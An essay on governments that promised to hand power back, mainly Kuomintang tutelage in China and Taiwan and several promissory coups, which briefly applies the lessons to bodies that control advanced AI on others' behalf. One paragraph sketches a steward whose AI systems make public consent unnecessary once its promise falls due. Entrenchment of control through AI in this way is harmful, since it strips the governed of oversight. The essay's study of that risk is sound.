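# Regimes that promised to hand power back: what separated kept handovers from postponed ones, and what this suggests for stewards of advanced AI

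## What a promise of temporary rule is, and how to tell whether it was kept

Some governments have justified holding power by promising to give it up one day. A party would rule until the people had learned to govern themselves, or an army would restore order and then return to barracks. One of the best documented of these promises is that of the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who wrote down how his own party's rule was to end. The last article of his *Programme of National Reconstruction*, signed in April 1924, called for a national election under a new constitution. Three months after the election, the government was to resign and hand its functions to an elected one.

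Sun died the next year. His party, the Kuomintang (the Chinese Nationalist Party), governed much of China from 1928. In 1947 it held a national election and put a constitution into force, and in May 1948 the old government duly dissolved itself. Chiang Kai-shek, who had led the old government, became president of the new one, with emergency powers that the party had introduced that spring and that were due to lapse after two years. The powers lasted nearly 43 years, according to the Taipei Times' history column *April 26 to May 2* (2021), and provided the legal basis for martial law, one-party rule and unlimited presidential terms. Chiang was still president when he died in 1975. By then his party had long since lost the mainland to the Communists and governed only Taiwan and some smaller islands.

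On paper, then, the Kuomintang carried out Sun's last article in 1948. Seeing what was wrong with that performance takes a few definitions.

### Tutelage, and what counts as handing over

Tutelage is rule that the rulers justify as temporary training or protection for people who, they claim, cannot yet govern themselves. A tutelary regime is a government that justifies its rule this way and promises that the tutelage will end. Sun Yat-sen brought the word into Chinese politics. In *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction* (1918), he called political tutelage a necessary stage between monarchy and a republic. Taiwan Review, a Taiwanese government magazine, later described it as a period in which the Kuomintang "exercised power on behalf of the people".

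A handover is the transfer of governing power to people whom the governed have chosen and whom the former rulers cannot overrule. Leaving office is not enough, as an earlier episode in Sun's life shows. When he became provisional president on 1 January 1912, he swore to step down once the despotic government had fallen, order had returned and other countries had recognised the republic. Taiwan Review's *Sun Yat-sen* (1971) credits him with keeping his word, because he soon resigned in favour of Yuan Shikai. But Yuan was a military strongman whom no popular vote had chosen, and the Chinese public gained no control over its government. He ruled harshly and tried to make himself emperor before he died in 1916.

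Conquerors, kings and ordinary dictators do not claim to rule temporarily. A conqueror points to victory, a king to birth, and a dictator perhaps to order, growth or national greatness. None of these claims implies that the rule will end, so subjects have no stated commitment to hold the ruler to. Foreign control can be presented as either open-ended or temporary. *Why the United States Shouldn't Run Venezuela* (Matheus, 2026) describes American control there after the removal of Nicolás Maduro as a period of tutelage, and warns of disaster for both countries if it drags on. That warning assumes the control is expected to end, unlike an open-ended conquest.

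Deciding which rulers made a promise can be difficult. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo introduced the term "promissory coup" for a seizure of power whose leaders publicly promise elections and a return to democracy. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), she applies the term to coups against elected governments and classifies them by the formal statement the plotters issued on taking power. Her *Supplemental Material* to the article (2016) lists the South Korean coup of 1961 as promissory. It excludes the Chilean coup of 1973, because the officers did not mention a future regime, and the Burmese coup of 1962, because the officers spoke of a revolutionary remaking of society.

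That rule is clear, but it covers only promises that rulers make on the first day. Any account of promised handovers should also include the regimes in Chile and Nigeria. Chile's junta (a group of officers who rule after taking power by force) wrote a timetable into a constitution seven years after its coup. Nigeria's officers took power in 1975 and set a date for civilian rule that year, but a list of coups against democracies would exclude their coup because they overthrew another military ruler.

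### Four ways the promise can turn out

- Kept: the rulers let an open election decide who governs, and then let the winners govern. Mali's army gave up power this way after overthrowing the one-party government of Moussa Traoré in 1991.
- Nominal: a formal transfer takes place and the old rulers still govern. Frank Bainimarama led Fiji's 2006 coup, ruled by decree for more than seven years, and then won the 2014 election.
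- Postponed: the date passes, or nobody declares the condition met, and the rulers stay. The Kuomintang set 1935 as the end of tutelage and governed straight through it.
- Kept, then reversed: the rulers leave and later take power back. Thailand's military allowed free elections in 2007, a year after its coup, and seized power again in 2014.

Postponed handovers here include abandoned ones, because a ruler who can reschedule a promised handover has little reason to announce that he has abandoned it. The leader of Haiti's 1991 coup called it "a correction of the democratic process", and in Bermeo's judgement the violence that followed made clear that the promised elections would never come. It took a foreign intervention to bring the elected president back in 1994. *Electoral Reversals*, a paper on what follows coups, contrasts Mali's officers with the Greek colonels, who also stayed until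 a crisis abroad forced them out.

Calling a handover postponed does not judge the rulers' motives. China was at war with Japan from 1937 to 1945, and some historians doubt that the Kuomintang could have built a democracy in those decades even if it had wanted to. A handover delayed with a good excuse still counts as postponed, and the excuse has to be examined separately.

When a handover is later reversed, the timing affects how we should judge the original promise. In March 2012, soldiers overthrew Mali's democracy, some twenty years after the army had stepped aside. It would be odd to hold that against the officers of the early 1990s. In Thailand, the same institution gave up power and took it back in under seven years, so the second coup does cast doubt on what the first promise was worth. No cut-off in years will sort every case, so it helps to ask whether the former rulers and the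 body they came from reversed the handover, or somebody else did.

### Why an election does not settle it

Elections are the most visible part of a handover, and the outgoing rulers usually organise them. Bermeo examined what followed the twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012. The coup-makers held a vote in every case except Haiti, after delays ranging from five months to more than six years. The coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

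Gambia shows why it is hard to classify a case in which the ruler holds an election and wins. Yahya Jammeh led a coup in 1994, staged sham elections in 1996 and 1997, and then won 53 percent in a 2001 vote that European Union and Commonwealth observers considered free and fair. A majority of Gambians may really have wanted him, but because he won, the vote didn't show whether he would leave office if he lost. That wasn't tested until he lost in December 2016. He rejected the result and went into exile after neighbouring states sent troops.

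A ruling party's defeat is therefore far more informative than its victory, and many of the firmest judgements about handovers rest on a defeat. While a party keeps winning, however, outsiders cannot tell whether it would accept a loss. Lee Teng-hui of the Kuomintang won Taiwan's first direct presidential election in 1996, and nobody could be certain how the party would respond to losing the presidency until it lost in 2000. *Presidents since 1947*, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, lists the opposition's Chen Shui-bian as president from that year.

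Who gets to vote matters too. Taiwan Review's *Re-election of President Chiang* (1972) reports that Chiang urged the National Assembly to find another leader, "but to no avail", and that it gave him a fifth six-year term with 1,308 votes. Most of its members had won their seats on the mainland in 1947, so the people Chiang governed in Taiwan had almost no part in the choice.

Even when a government holds an honest vote and loses, the winners may be unable to govern. Linz and Stepan (1996), in *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, treat free and contested elections as necessary but by no means sufficient for a completed transition. Their example is Chile, where in 1996, six years after an elected president took office, the government still lacked the power, in law and in fact, to decide policy in many significant areas. The usual obstacle is a reserved power, meaning an office, veto or block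 of seats that the old rulers keep after a handover. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation*, makes the same point using Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between a first transition, which installs an elected government, and a second, which makes a democratic regime work.

Even when a coup's opponents win the later election, the promised improvement may not follow. Opponents won in five of the countries Bermeo studied, but she found a substantial gain in political and civil rights in only one of the five, Lesotho. The quality of the new government is a separate question from whether the old rulers left, but it is still fair to ask when those rulers justified their coup as a repair of democracy.

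### The commitment problem

People have reason to doubt a ruler's promise to leave even before it falls due. He makes it when he needs others to accept him, such as rival commanders, foreign governments, or a public that might otherwise resist. It falls due years later, when he commands the army, appoints the judges and runs the body that counts the votes. If he then prefers to stay, the people he promised may be unable to remove him, and they could have foreseen this at the start. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody can rely on a promise because its maker will be free to break it, and will gain by doing so, once it falls due.

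In June 1929 a Kuomintang party conference limited tutelage to six years, so that it would end by 1935. The American envoy to China reported the declaration to Washington in *The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State*. The same dispatch describes a government that had just come close to war with the northern general Feng Yuxiang and was bargaining with two more commanders for their support. MacMurray did not connect the promise to these troubles, but a party in that position had good reason to present its rule as short.

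The emergency powers of 1948 followed the same course. Wang Shih-chieh, who helped to propose them, feared that amending a brand-new constitution would look like contempt for the law. "Our proposed act is temporary," he wrote, as quoted in the Taipei Times column. The expiry date made the powers acceptable. In 1954 the party, by then in firm control of Taiwan, extended them indefinitely.

A promise of temporary rule can fail even if the ruler who made it was sincere. Sun died eleven months after signing his programme, and the decision to honour it fell to successors who had inherited his office and army but had not made the promise. The public also cannot tell a sincere ruler from an insincere one, because both would use the same words. Yet Nigeria's officers had the means to stay in 1979 and left on the day they had named, so the decision must depend on more than the ability to refuse, beginning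 with what rulers stand to lose by leaving.

People who think about the control of advanced AI look to this record because an AI steward might make a similar promise. An AI steward is a person, company, government or other body that controls advanced AI on others' behalf and says the arrangement is temporary. It would make its promise while it still needed the consent of legislators, investors and the public, but would have to keep it later, when its AI systems might have made that consent much less necessary.

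### The main cases

Some promises of temporary rule set a termination date, a fixed day or period after which the rule must stop. Others set a termination condition, a state of affairs that must come about first, and these need a certifier to decide whether the condition has been met. Taiwan's emergency powers initially had a termination date but later had a termination condition instead. In the amended text of the National Assembly's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948), the certifier was the president, whose own powers would shrink when the emergency ended.

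| Case | Promise | Date or condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuomintang in China, 1928–1948 | Constitutional government after a period of training | 1935 at the latest, under the party's 1929 declaration | Postponed, then nominal in 1948 |
| Soviet party, 1917–1991 | The state itself would wither away | The end of class divisions; the party's 1961 programme expected communism to be largely in place by 1980 | Postponed until the party lost power in 1991 |
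| Turkey's single-party republic, 1923–1950 | Competitive politics at a later stage | No fixed date | Kept: the ruling party lost the 1950 election and left |
| Nigeria, 1975–1979 | Return to civilian rule | 1 October 1979 | Kept on the day, then reversed by the army on 31 December 1983 |
| Nigeria, 1985–1993 | Return to civilian rule | 1990, later moved to 1992 and then 1993 | Postponed: the military ruler annulled the June 1993 election |
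| Chile, 1973–1990 | None at the coup; a timetable in the 1980 constitution | A plebiscite, which the junta held in 1988 | Elected president in 1990, with reserved powers for the old rulers |
| South Korea, from 1961 | Civilian government, with the officers back in barracks | 1963 | Nominal: the coup leader left the army and won the presidency; open presidential elections returned in 1987 |
| Taiwan, 1948–2000 | Emergency powers would lapse | Two years; later, whenever the president declared the rebellion over | Postponed until 1991, kept by 2000 |

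Several of these entries are open to argument. Chile falls between "kept" and "nominal". The opposition won the presidency and governed from 1990, which did not happen in Fiji in 2014, but the former dictator remained army commander until 1998 and appointed senators kept their seats until the reforms of 2005. In Turkey, the army overthrew the winners of the 1950 election in 1960. Turkey is still listed as "kept" because the coup was carried out by the army, not by the party that had handed over power.

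The Soviet promise that the state would wither away fits the scheme least well, because it described no successor and left the party to judge how far the withering had gone. Sun, the Nigerian officers and the Chilean junta all described a successor, so an observer could check whether that successor had taken over.

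## The argument that the people are not yet ready

A ruler who promises to leave later has to explain why he should not leave now. The usual explanation is that the governed lack the competence or the conditions for self-rule and must first acquire them. This readiness argument has five premises, though most versions leave some of them unstated.

1. Self-rule requires a certain competence, such as literacy, political experience or a habit of obeying the law.
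2. The people do not have it yet.
3. The rulers do have it, and they mean to use it for the people's good.
4. Government by these rulers will give the people what they lack.
5. The rulers will recognise when the people are ready, and will then leave.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If the people are unready but their rulers are no better, or if the rulers' government teaches nothing, postponing self-rule benefits no one. Defenders of tutelage usually concentrate on the people's shortcomings, which are easy to document, and take the claims about the rulers for granted. Most of the good criticism has challenged those claims.

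### Mill's despot and Sun's schoolboy

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, gave the argument its best-known liberal form. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that the principle of liberty did not apply until people could improve through free and equal discussion. Until then, despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", "provided the end be their improvement" and the despot's methods actually achieved it. Many rulers have borrowed the argument without the last condition. Under that condition, a despot whose subjects are no more capable after thirty years has lost his justification, however good his intentions.

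Mill described the required competence in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). A people must be willing to accept free government, willing and able to do what preserves it, and willing and able to carry out the duties it gives them. They can fail, for instance, by surrendering their liberties to a great man in a burst of enthusiasm. In a recent example from France, voters elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte president in 1848, and he overthrew the republic three years later. A majority then voted to let him stay, as the political scientist Sheri Berman recounts in *How Democracy Was Born* (2007). So the premise that self-rule takes some competence is hard to dismiss.

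The same book by Mill contains one of the best objections to the idea that rulers can make people competent to govern themselves. He called it a pernicious misconception that a good despot would provide the best government, because people with no part in public affairs become passive. He thought people acquired public spirit by serving on juries and in parish offices, so it is unclear how a despot could train anybody for freedom. Mill answered that some peoples had to learn obedience first, and that others needed a government of leading-strings, the straps with which parents held up toddlers. He accepted such a government only as a way of teaching people to govern themselves, but he set out no procedure for deciding when it should end.

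Sun was answering a cruder argument from men like Yuan Shikai, who claimed that the Chinese lacked the knowledge for a republic and were therefore unfit to have one. Sun granted that the knowledge was missing and blamed several thousand years of absolute monarchy. But he wrote that people could learn, since even an ox can learn to plough and a horse to carry a rider. He compared his opponents' argument to telling a father that his son cannot go to school because he does not know the written characters, when that is exactly why the boy must go. Sun concluded that China needed a republic "just as a boy needs school", and that the Chinese needed a farsighted revolutionary government to train them, as a schoolboy needs good teachers.

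Sun conflated two arguments here. He first argued that people learn self-government by living in a republic, so their ignorance is a reason to begin at once. A sentence later, he argued that the revolutionary government must finish teaching them before they can fully govern themselves. A critic could accept the first argument and use it against the second.

Pupils also have safeguards that the Kuomintang could not offer. Parents can take a child out of a school, somebody besides the teacher usually has a say in what counts as passing, and a teacher who holds a pupil back does not run the pupil's household in the meantime.

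### Hu Shi and Luo Longji against the Kuomintang

The strongest challenge to Sun's argument came from Chinese writers living under the government that claimed to apply it. Between 1929 and 1931, the Shanghai magazine *Crescent* published a series of attacks on Kuomintang tutelage. The two main critics were Hu Shi, a philosopher who had studied at Cornell and Columbia, and Luo Longji, a political scientist who had studied in London under the socialist theorist Harold Laski.

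Hu began with the decree of 20 April 1929, in which the government announced that, since tutelage had begun, nobody might unlawfully violate another person's body, liberty or property. In *Failure of Law in Nationalist China*, an English translation that the North-China Herald printed that June, Hu pointed out that the decree bound private individuals and corporations but did not mention the government. Yet officials and party branches were committing many of the worst violations. By Hu's count, the case of a merchant in Tangshan came eleven days after the decree. Soldiers had accused the merchant of buying arms from deserters. They flogged him until the bamboo broke, and released him only after the town's businesses shut in protest.

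Hu also described a proposal by a Shanghai official named Chen, who thought the courts demanded too much proof. Under Chen's plan, a certificate from a provincial party branch would be conclusive evidence that someone was a counter-revolutionary. Hu wrote to the head of the judiciary to ask whether any civilised country had ever done such a thing. He sent a copy to a news agency, but the censor banned the letter.

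The argument for delay depends on the premise that the rulers already have the competence the people lack. In another essay of 1929, on when China could have a constitution, Hu argued that officials and party men needed practice in living under law, just as ordinary people needed practice in living as citizens. He also argued that voters need little specialist knowledge and gain the experience they do need by taking part. In his view, tutelage without a constitution was simply autocracy, which could not train a people for democracy.

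Even so, Hu did not ask the Kuomintang to end tutelage. He asked, at minimum, for a provisional constitution for the tutelage period that would let a court try anyone who violated a citizen's rights, from a colonel to the chairman of the government. He could cite Sun's earlier plans, which had included such a constitution. Sun's last programme, of 1924, mentioned neither a provisional constitution nor a length for tutelage. Hu thought it "a grave mistake" to read this omission as permission to continue tutelage indefinitely.

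Luo rejected tutelage. He compared citizens to the shareholders of a company, who need no period of managerial autocracy before they may exercise control. This objection goes deeper than Hu's because it makes the people's competence largely irrelevant. Shareholders may vote because they own shares, whether or not they understand accounting. A bad electorate can ruin a minority that voted the other way, whereas a bad shareholder mostly loses her own money. But that is a reason to limit what any government may do, including a government of tutors.

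In 1931 the Kuomintang issued a provisional constitution, which tested Hu's compromise. Luo examined the constitution clause by clause in an essay collected in *羅隆基文集* (2022). Article 2 placed sovereignty in the whole people, but Article 30 had the party's congress exercise the central governing power on their behalf, and its executive committee do so between congresses. Luo compared this to a mother who tells her child that the savings are his, but that he may not spend them and she will look after them for now. Eventually she spends them herself. He thought it would be more honest to write that sovereignty belonged to the party.

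Luo found the next article even stranger because it put the government in charge of training the people to use their powers of election, recall, initiative and referendum. If those powers applied to the national government, he wrote, the government would in effect be electing and dismissing itself. The chapter on rights had a similar defect. It granted freedom of speech, the press and assembly, but let the government suspend or restrict each of them "according to law", and the party wrote the laws. A Shanghai newspaper counted 41 references to law in the draft's 82 articles.

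Hu got his provisional constitution on paper, but it did not do what he wanted because no one outside the party could enforce it against the party. Luo was right about the document. This does not settle the wider disagreement, because China never tried a constitution backed by independent courts, which might have made tutelage tolerable.

The argument resumed between 1933 and 1937 in another magazine, *Independent Critique*, when Japan already occupied Manchuria. Hsieh (2013), in *The Debate between Democracy and Dictatorship in Independent Critique*, describes how the historian Jiang Tingfu argued that only a dictator with overwhelming force could defeat the warlords and unify the country. Hu replied that a parliament would do more to unify it, because people who took part in public affairs would come to identify with the nation as well as with their own district. He also turned the school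 comparison around, writing that constitutional democracy was kindergarten politics, well suited to a people with little political experience, whereas a modern dictatorship demanded a kind of talent that China did not have. This was partly a provocation, but it exposed an assumption common among people who think a country too backward for democracy, which is that it could still produce a competent dictatorship.

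Neither man saw the promise kept. The education ministry reprimanded Hu in 1929, and the authorities briefly arrested Luo in 1930. Hu served Chiang's government as ambassador in Washington from 1938 to 1942. According to the introduction to *Power of Freedom* (2022), a collection of his political writings, he went into exile in the United States in 1949, moved to Taiwan in 1958 to head its national academy, and died there in 1962. The emergency powers of 1948 were still in force when he died.

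Luo worked with the Communists in the 1940s and became a minister in their government, which turned on him in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 and removed him from office. He died in disgrace in 1965. Zhao (2025) argues in *Luo Longji and the Fate of Chinese Liberalism, 1919–1965* that Luo had always wanted a strong state to express the people's will, and so had little defence once the Communists claimed the right to define who "the people" were. If Zhao is right, Luo saw through the Nationalists' claim to act for the people but was much less guarded when the Communists made the same claim.

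### Institutions before elections

The modern version of this argument concerns institutions and draws on the wars and failed democracies of the 1990s; few scholars now call whole peoples immature. The American political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued after the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Soviet Union that democratising states are more prone to conflict than stable autocracies. In Berman's summary, they held that an effective state, the rule of law, organised parties and professional news media should come before democratisation, and that attempts at democracy without them may lead to war and set back real progress for a long time. The journalist Fareed Zakaria worried more about elected leaders who violated rights, and thought authoritarian regimes were often better placed than weak democracies to lay the groundwork for democracy.

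The best-known reply came from Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. In *How Democracies Emerge* (2007), he called this view the "sequencing fallacy". His main objection was that it overestimates autocrats' willingness and ability to build the foundations of democracy. An independent court or a free press would help a future democracy, but it threatens the autocrat who is supposed to create it. Where conditions were poor, Carothers proposed introducing political competition gradually instead of putting it off altogether. According to a summary of his article on the development research site GSDRC, he also warned that sequencing helps to postpone democracy indefinitely.

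Carothers was not optimistic about elections. He had argued in 2002 that reformers could not simply get round a country's structural problems, as Haggard and Kaufman (2025) point out in *Democratization During the Third Wave*. By then, many of the later transitions in the wave of democratisation that began in 1974 had ended in regimes that held elections but tolerated only limited opposition. So he and the sequencers agree on much about the obstacles but disagree about whether an autocrat is likely to remove them.

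European history mostly supports Carothers. Berman argues that very few of today's stable democracies followed the orderly path that people attribute to England, where liberal institutions and a working state came first. Imperial Germany is a difficult case for the sequencers because it had several of the supposed preconditions and its rulers still kept power. From 1871 it had a fairly efficient civil service, the rule of law and an elected parliament with limited powers. By 1914 most voters backed parties that favoured political liberalisation. The rulers responded by trying to silence reformers, and some conservatives were willing to risk military adventures to prevent democracy.

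France, by contrast, attempted democracy early and failed repeatedly. The republic of the 1790s executed between 20,000 and 40,000 people during the Terror and ended in Napoleon's dictatorship. Berman nevertheless finds lasting gains. When the monarchy returned in 1814, the king had to accept a constitution with a parliament and equality before the law. Defenders of waiting tend to overlook that a failed attempt can leave a country better prepared for the next one. But these gains do not excuse the Terror, and Mansfield and Snyder's warning about the harm early attempts can do still stands.

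### Resolution 1514

Colonial powers also argued that the peoples they ruled were not ready to govern themselves, and in 1960 most of the world's governments rejected that argument. The United Nations Charter of 1945 had asked states with colonies to develop self-government according to the peoples' "varying stages of advancement". On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, among them Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The resolution's third paragraph declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The fifth called for immediate steps to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the peoples of colonies and trust territories.

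The Assembly did not claim that every colony was well prepared, and the Congo clearly was not. When it became independent of Belgium in June 1960, it had fewer than thirty university graduates and no Congolese army officers, and the army mutinied within a week. Defenders of gradual decolonisation could cite this as proof that the Congolese had needed more time, but Belgium had controlled the colony's schools and army for half a century. As late as 1955, a Belgian academic, Jef van Bilsen, had caused an outcry at home by proposing independence in thirty years. The word "pretext" in the resolution makes sense because, if lack of preparation justified further rule, a government could stay for ever by preparing nobody.

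A flat ban on delay also rules out the delays that would have helped. A few years spent training Congolese officers and administrators might well have saved lives. In voting for the ban, the Assembly in effect judged that colonial powers could not be trusted to tell useful delays from delays that merely suited them. The resolution also covered only foreign rule, so it offered nothing to people living under a tutelary regime of their own nationality, or under a liberation movement that took over from the colonial power and then stayed in power.

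### What income and schooling predict

Statistics can help answer whether countries need a certain level of wealth or education before they can govern themselves. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, a pattern the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset emphasized in 1959. This could be because dictatorships turn into democracies as they grow richer, or because democracies start at any level of income, for all sorts of reasons, but survive mainly where people are well off.

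*Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) uses data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 to test whether income predicts when dictatorships end and whether democracies last. Income was a poor predictor of when a dictatorship would end. The chance of a transition rose with income up to a middling level and then fell, because some rich dictatorships were very stable. Income did predict whether a democracy would last. In countries with incomes below $1,000 a head, in 1985 prices, a democracy's expected lifespan was about eight years. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, at $6,055 a head.

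Later tests have complicated the first result more than the second. In *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), Carles Boix and Susan Stokes extended the data back into the nineteenth century and found that higher income did make transitions more likely, especially before 1950. In *From Education to Democracy?* (2005) and *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found no tendency for countries to become more democratic as they grew better schooled or richer, after allowing for fixed differences between countries. Matteo Bobba and Decio Coviello re-examined the schooling result in 2007 with another statistical method and found that education did matter, so whether schooling brings about democracy remains an open question.

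The finding on survival gives some support to the claim that conditions matter, since a handover in a very poor country is more likely to be reversed. But this is an average. India, where fewer than one adult in four could read at independence, has been a democracy ever since, except during the Emergency of 1975–77. The finding also gives no reason to think that a dictator will create the missing conditions. Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that total income had grown at about the same rate under dictatorships as under democracies, so a country that postpones self-rule until it is richer should not expect to become richer any sooner.

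### Making a readiness claim testable

Some claims that a people is not ready are surely true, at least for a while, but a ruler who says "not yet" usually leaves his subjects no way to check whether he is right.

A ruler who says the people are not yet ready to govern themselves could let them check that claim by fixing a measure in advance, such as a literacy rate or a set number of districts whose elected councils have served a full term. "Political maturity" would not work as a measure, because he can go on finding signs of immaturity for as long as he likes. The choice will always be somewhat arbitrary, and no literacy rate guarantees good government. But with a fixed threshold, both sides can see whether the country has reached it, and a ruler who raises it later has to do so in public.

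Someone other than the ruler also needs to judge whether the people have met the measure. A government that counts its own literate citizens can miscount them, and a party that certifies its own success has a strong motive to find one more task unfinished. The judge might be a court, a foreign body, or the people themselves, voting in a referendum on whether tutelage should continue. Courts depend on governments for enforcement, foreign bodies have their own interests, and in a referendum the supposedly incompetent would be judging their own competence. But all of them have less of a stake than the ruler in whether he stays.

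A fair test should also specify what happens if the people make no progress. Mill's proviso implies that failure should count against the rulers, because they controlled the schools, the courts and the local councils. Rulers nearly always conclude the opposite and ask for more time. If the terms allow that, a government that builds no schools can cite its people's illiteracy as a reason to stay in power.

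## How the end of tutelage was written down: China from 1918 to 1948 and the Philippines

Sun Yat-sen wrote two sets of terms for ending tutelage. In 1918 his terms were mostly fixed periods of years. In 1924 he dropped almost all of these and listed what each part of China had to achieve first. The Kuomintang took the second text as its guide when it came to power in 1928 and added its own deadline, which it missed.

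### Sun's two texts

Sun's 1918 programme set a three-year timetable for each district (*hsien*, roughly a county), starting when the fighting there stopped. The district would receive a provisional constitution defining its citizens' rights and the revolutionary government's powers, and at the end of the three years its people would elect their own officers. Six years after China as a whole became politically stable, every district that was by then fully self-governing would elect one member of a national assembly. The assembly would adopt a constitution, and the revolutionary government would hand its powers to an elected president.

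Six years later Sun replaced both periods with conditions. Before a district could elect its chief officer and lawmakers, it needed a completed census, a land survey, an efficient police force and roads throughout its territory. Its people had to be able to use four rights: election, recall, initiative (proposing laws) and referendum. They also had to pledge to carry out the principles of the revolution. Once every district in a province had qualified, the province would enter constitutional government. Once more than half the provinces had done so, a national congress would meet to decide on a constitution. The only deadline left was three months for the old government to resign.

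Neither text said who would certify that its conditions had been met. This mattered less in 1918, because anyone can count three years or six, but somebody still had to judge that the fighting had stopped or that the country was stable before the counting could begin. The 1924 text required a judgement at almost every step, such as whether a police force was efficient enough. The central government was to send out the trained officers who prepared each district and set an examination that all officials, including elected ones, had to pass, so in practice the party would be judging its own work.

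Two of the 1924 conditions were odd. People had to be capable of electing and recalling officials before they were entitled to elect any, so they had to practise on something other than real offices. And because of the pledge, a district whose citizens preferred another party's principles could not qualify, even if it met the other conditions, such as the one on roads.

The two texts also treated slow districts differently. Under the 1918 plan, a slow district lost its seat in the assembly and the others went ahead without it, whereas under the 1924 plan a slow district held back its whole province, and enough slow provinces held back the country.

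Suppose, using invented numbers, that a province has 60 districts and each has a 90 per cent chance of qualifying by some deadline, independently of the rest. On average 54 of them will qualify, but the chance that all 60 will is 0.9^60, or about 0.2 per cent. For even odds that all 60 qualify, each district would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent.

The independence assumption understates the province's chance of qualifying, because districts in one province share a governor, a harvest and often a war, and so tend to succeed or fail together. If a single cause decided the outcome for every district, the province's chance would rise to 90 per cent. Real provinces would fall somewhere in between. The calculation also treats qualifying as a matter of luck, although a government that wanted to delay needed only to find fault with one district.

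Districts could try again. If a district that had not yet qualified had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, and never lost its status afterwards, more than half the districts should qualify by the seventh year. The odds would not favour all 60 having qualified until the 43rd year. Sun allowed for slow provinces by requiring only a majority of them, but he made no such allowance for districts.

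### A date on top of the conditions

In June 1929 a party conference limited tutelage to six years, which partly restored the certainty of the 1918 plan. The same conference ordered district self-government to be completed by the end of 1934, according to *從訓政到憲政* ("From Tutelage to Constitutional Government"), a Chinese-language history of the transition. China now had a date for the whole process as well as Sun's conditions for its parts, but nobody had settled which would prevail if the districts were not ready by 1935.

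The provisional constitution of 1931 also left the end of tutelage unsettled. It repeated Sun's condition of 1924, that a permanent constitution would follow once a majority of the provinces had reached constitutional government. As Linebarger explains in *The China of Chiang K'ai-Shek* (1943), the Kuomintang's Central Executive Committee had the power to interpret the document, so the party could decide whether its period of tutelage was over. Linebarger, an American political scientist who interviewed both Chiang and his opponents, thought this arrangement at least honest about who held power.

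The party's leaders disagreed about what tutelage was for. *Party vs. Government* (Iwatani, 2007) traces the failure of tutelage partly to a clash between Chiang Kai-shek and Hu Hanmin, a close associate of Sun's who headed the legislature. Hu thought tutelage should return political rights from the warlords to the people. He wanted the party to teach people to use those rights, and he tried to stop power from collecting in government offices, where a soldier might seize it. Chiang wanted to stabilise society first, by eliminating the Communists, and to concentrate power in a government he controlled.

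Hu, who was no liberal, opposed the provisional constitution. Nanjing had earlier claimed that Sun's 1924 programme already served as one, but the party's left wing under Wang Jingwei rejected this, according to *The Tutelary State and National Revolution in Kuomintang Ideology, 1928–31* (1971). In February 1931 Chiang put Hu under house arrest while they were quarrelling over the document, and Hu's supporters in the south soon set up a rival government. By Iwatani's account, the party, meant to be the country's tutor, ended up under the tutelage of Chiang's government. Training ordinary Chinese in self-rule now had to wait for a military victory.

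### What the party built in the districts

The 1934 deadline for the districts is a useful test because it fell well before the full-scale war with Japan. On paper, the government had organised the districts throughout the country by the end of 1931. But Wada (2026), in *理念と便宜の交錯*, a Japanese study of Kuomintang local government, quotes the Interior Ministry's admission at the end of 1932 that not one case had achieved the expected results. The offices that were meant to prepare people for self-government had become the lowest level of the administration, delivering documents and collecting levies.

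The government had divided each district into wards, and much of the trouble arose there. Provincial governments appointed the ward heads. Residents were to elect them later, but the law let the province decide when, so even at this level the people who held the power of appointment chose when to give it up. Many ward heads were former officials or local strongmen. Some raised private taxes and kept armed followers, and a district magistrate with no troops of his own usually had to tolerate it.

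From 1932 the campaigns against Communist bases took local government further from Sun's plan. Chiang told magistrates in the war zones to "militarise", had them serve as military judges, and placed them under inspectors who answered to the army's regional headquarters. These changes made some districts easier to govern and may have made sense as a way to fight an insurgency, but they did nothing to prepare anyone for an election. Wada points out that most of the reforms tried in the war zones later spread to the rest of the country.

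Chinese towns and districts had experimented with local self-government since the last years of the empire, so the Kuomintang did not start from nothing. Schoppa's *Local Self-Government in Zhejiang, 1909-1927* follows one province's experiment to its "destruction with the coming of Guomindang control". Zhejiang was Chiang's home province and lay close to his capital, so distant warlords are hard to blame for what happened there. In the town of Ching Ho, C. Martin Wilbur saw "very little self-government" in the new system, in which a police chief under the county's direct control played a part. The party could not find enough members there to form a proper district branch.

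### Four dates for one assembly

In September 1931 Japan seized Manchuria, and at first the invasion sped up work on a constitution. The government called an emergency conference of prominent citizens, which met in April 1932 and urged it to end tutelage on schedule. That December the party agreed to convene a national assembly in March 1935 to adopt a constitution. Sun Fo, Sun Yat-sen's son, had proposed the plan as part of a programme for saving the country. He argued that a nation facing invasion needed its people behind the government, whereas later defenders of delay would cite the same danger as a reason to wait.

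The assembly then missed four dates, which can be reconstructed from *從訓政到憲政*.

| Decision | Assembly due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1932 | March 1935 | The party was still reviewing the draft constitution |
| December 1935 | 12 November 1936 | The party postponed it in October 1936 because the elections were unfinished |
| February 1937 | 12 November 1937 | Full-scale war with Japan broke out in the summer |
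| November 1939 | 12 November 1940 | The party postponed it in September 1940 and set no new date |

The drafting was fairly open. The legislature, now under Sun Fo, published early versions in the newspapers and collected hundreds of comments. It passed a full draft in October 1934, in time for the March assembly. The party's central committee then asked its standing committee to review the text, and the review took until October 1935. The reviewers wanted looser limits on executive power, and the legislature rewrote the draft in about a week. By the time the central committee responded to the new version, the six years were over. It found the draft broadly sound but thought there should be ample time to study it in detail.

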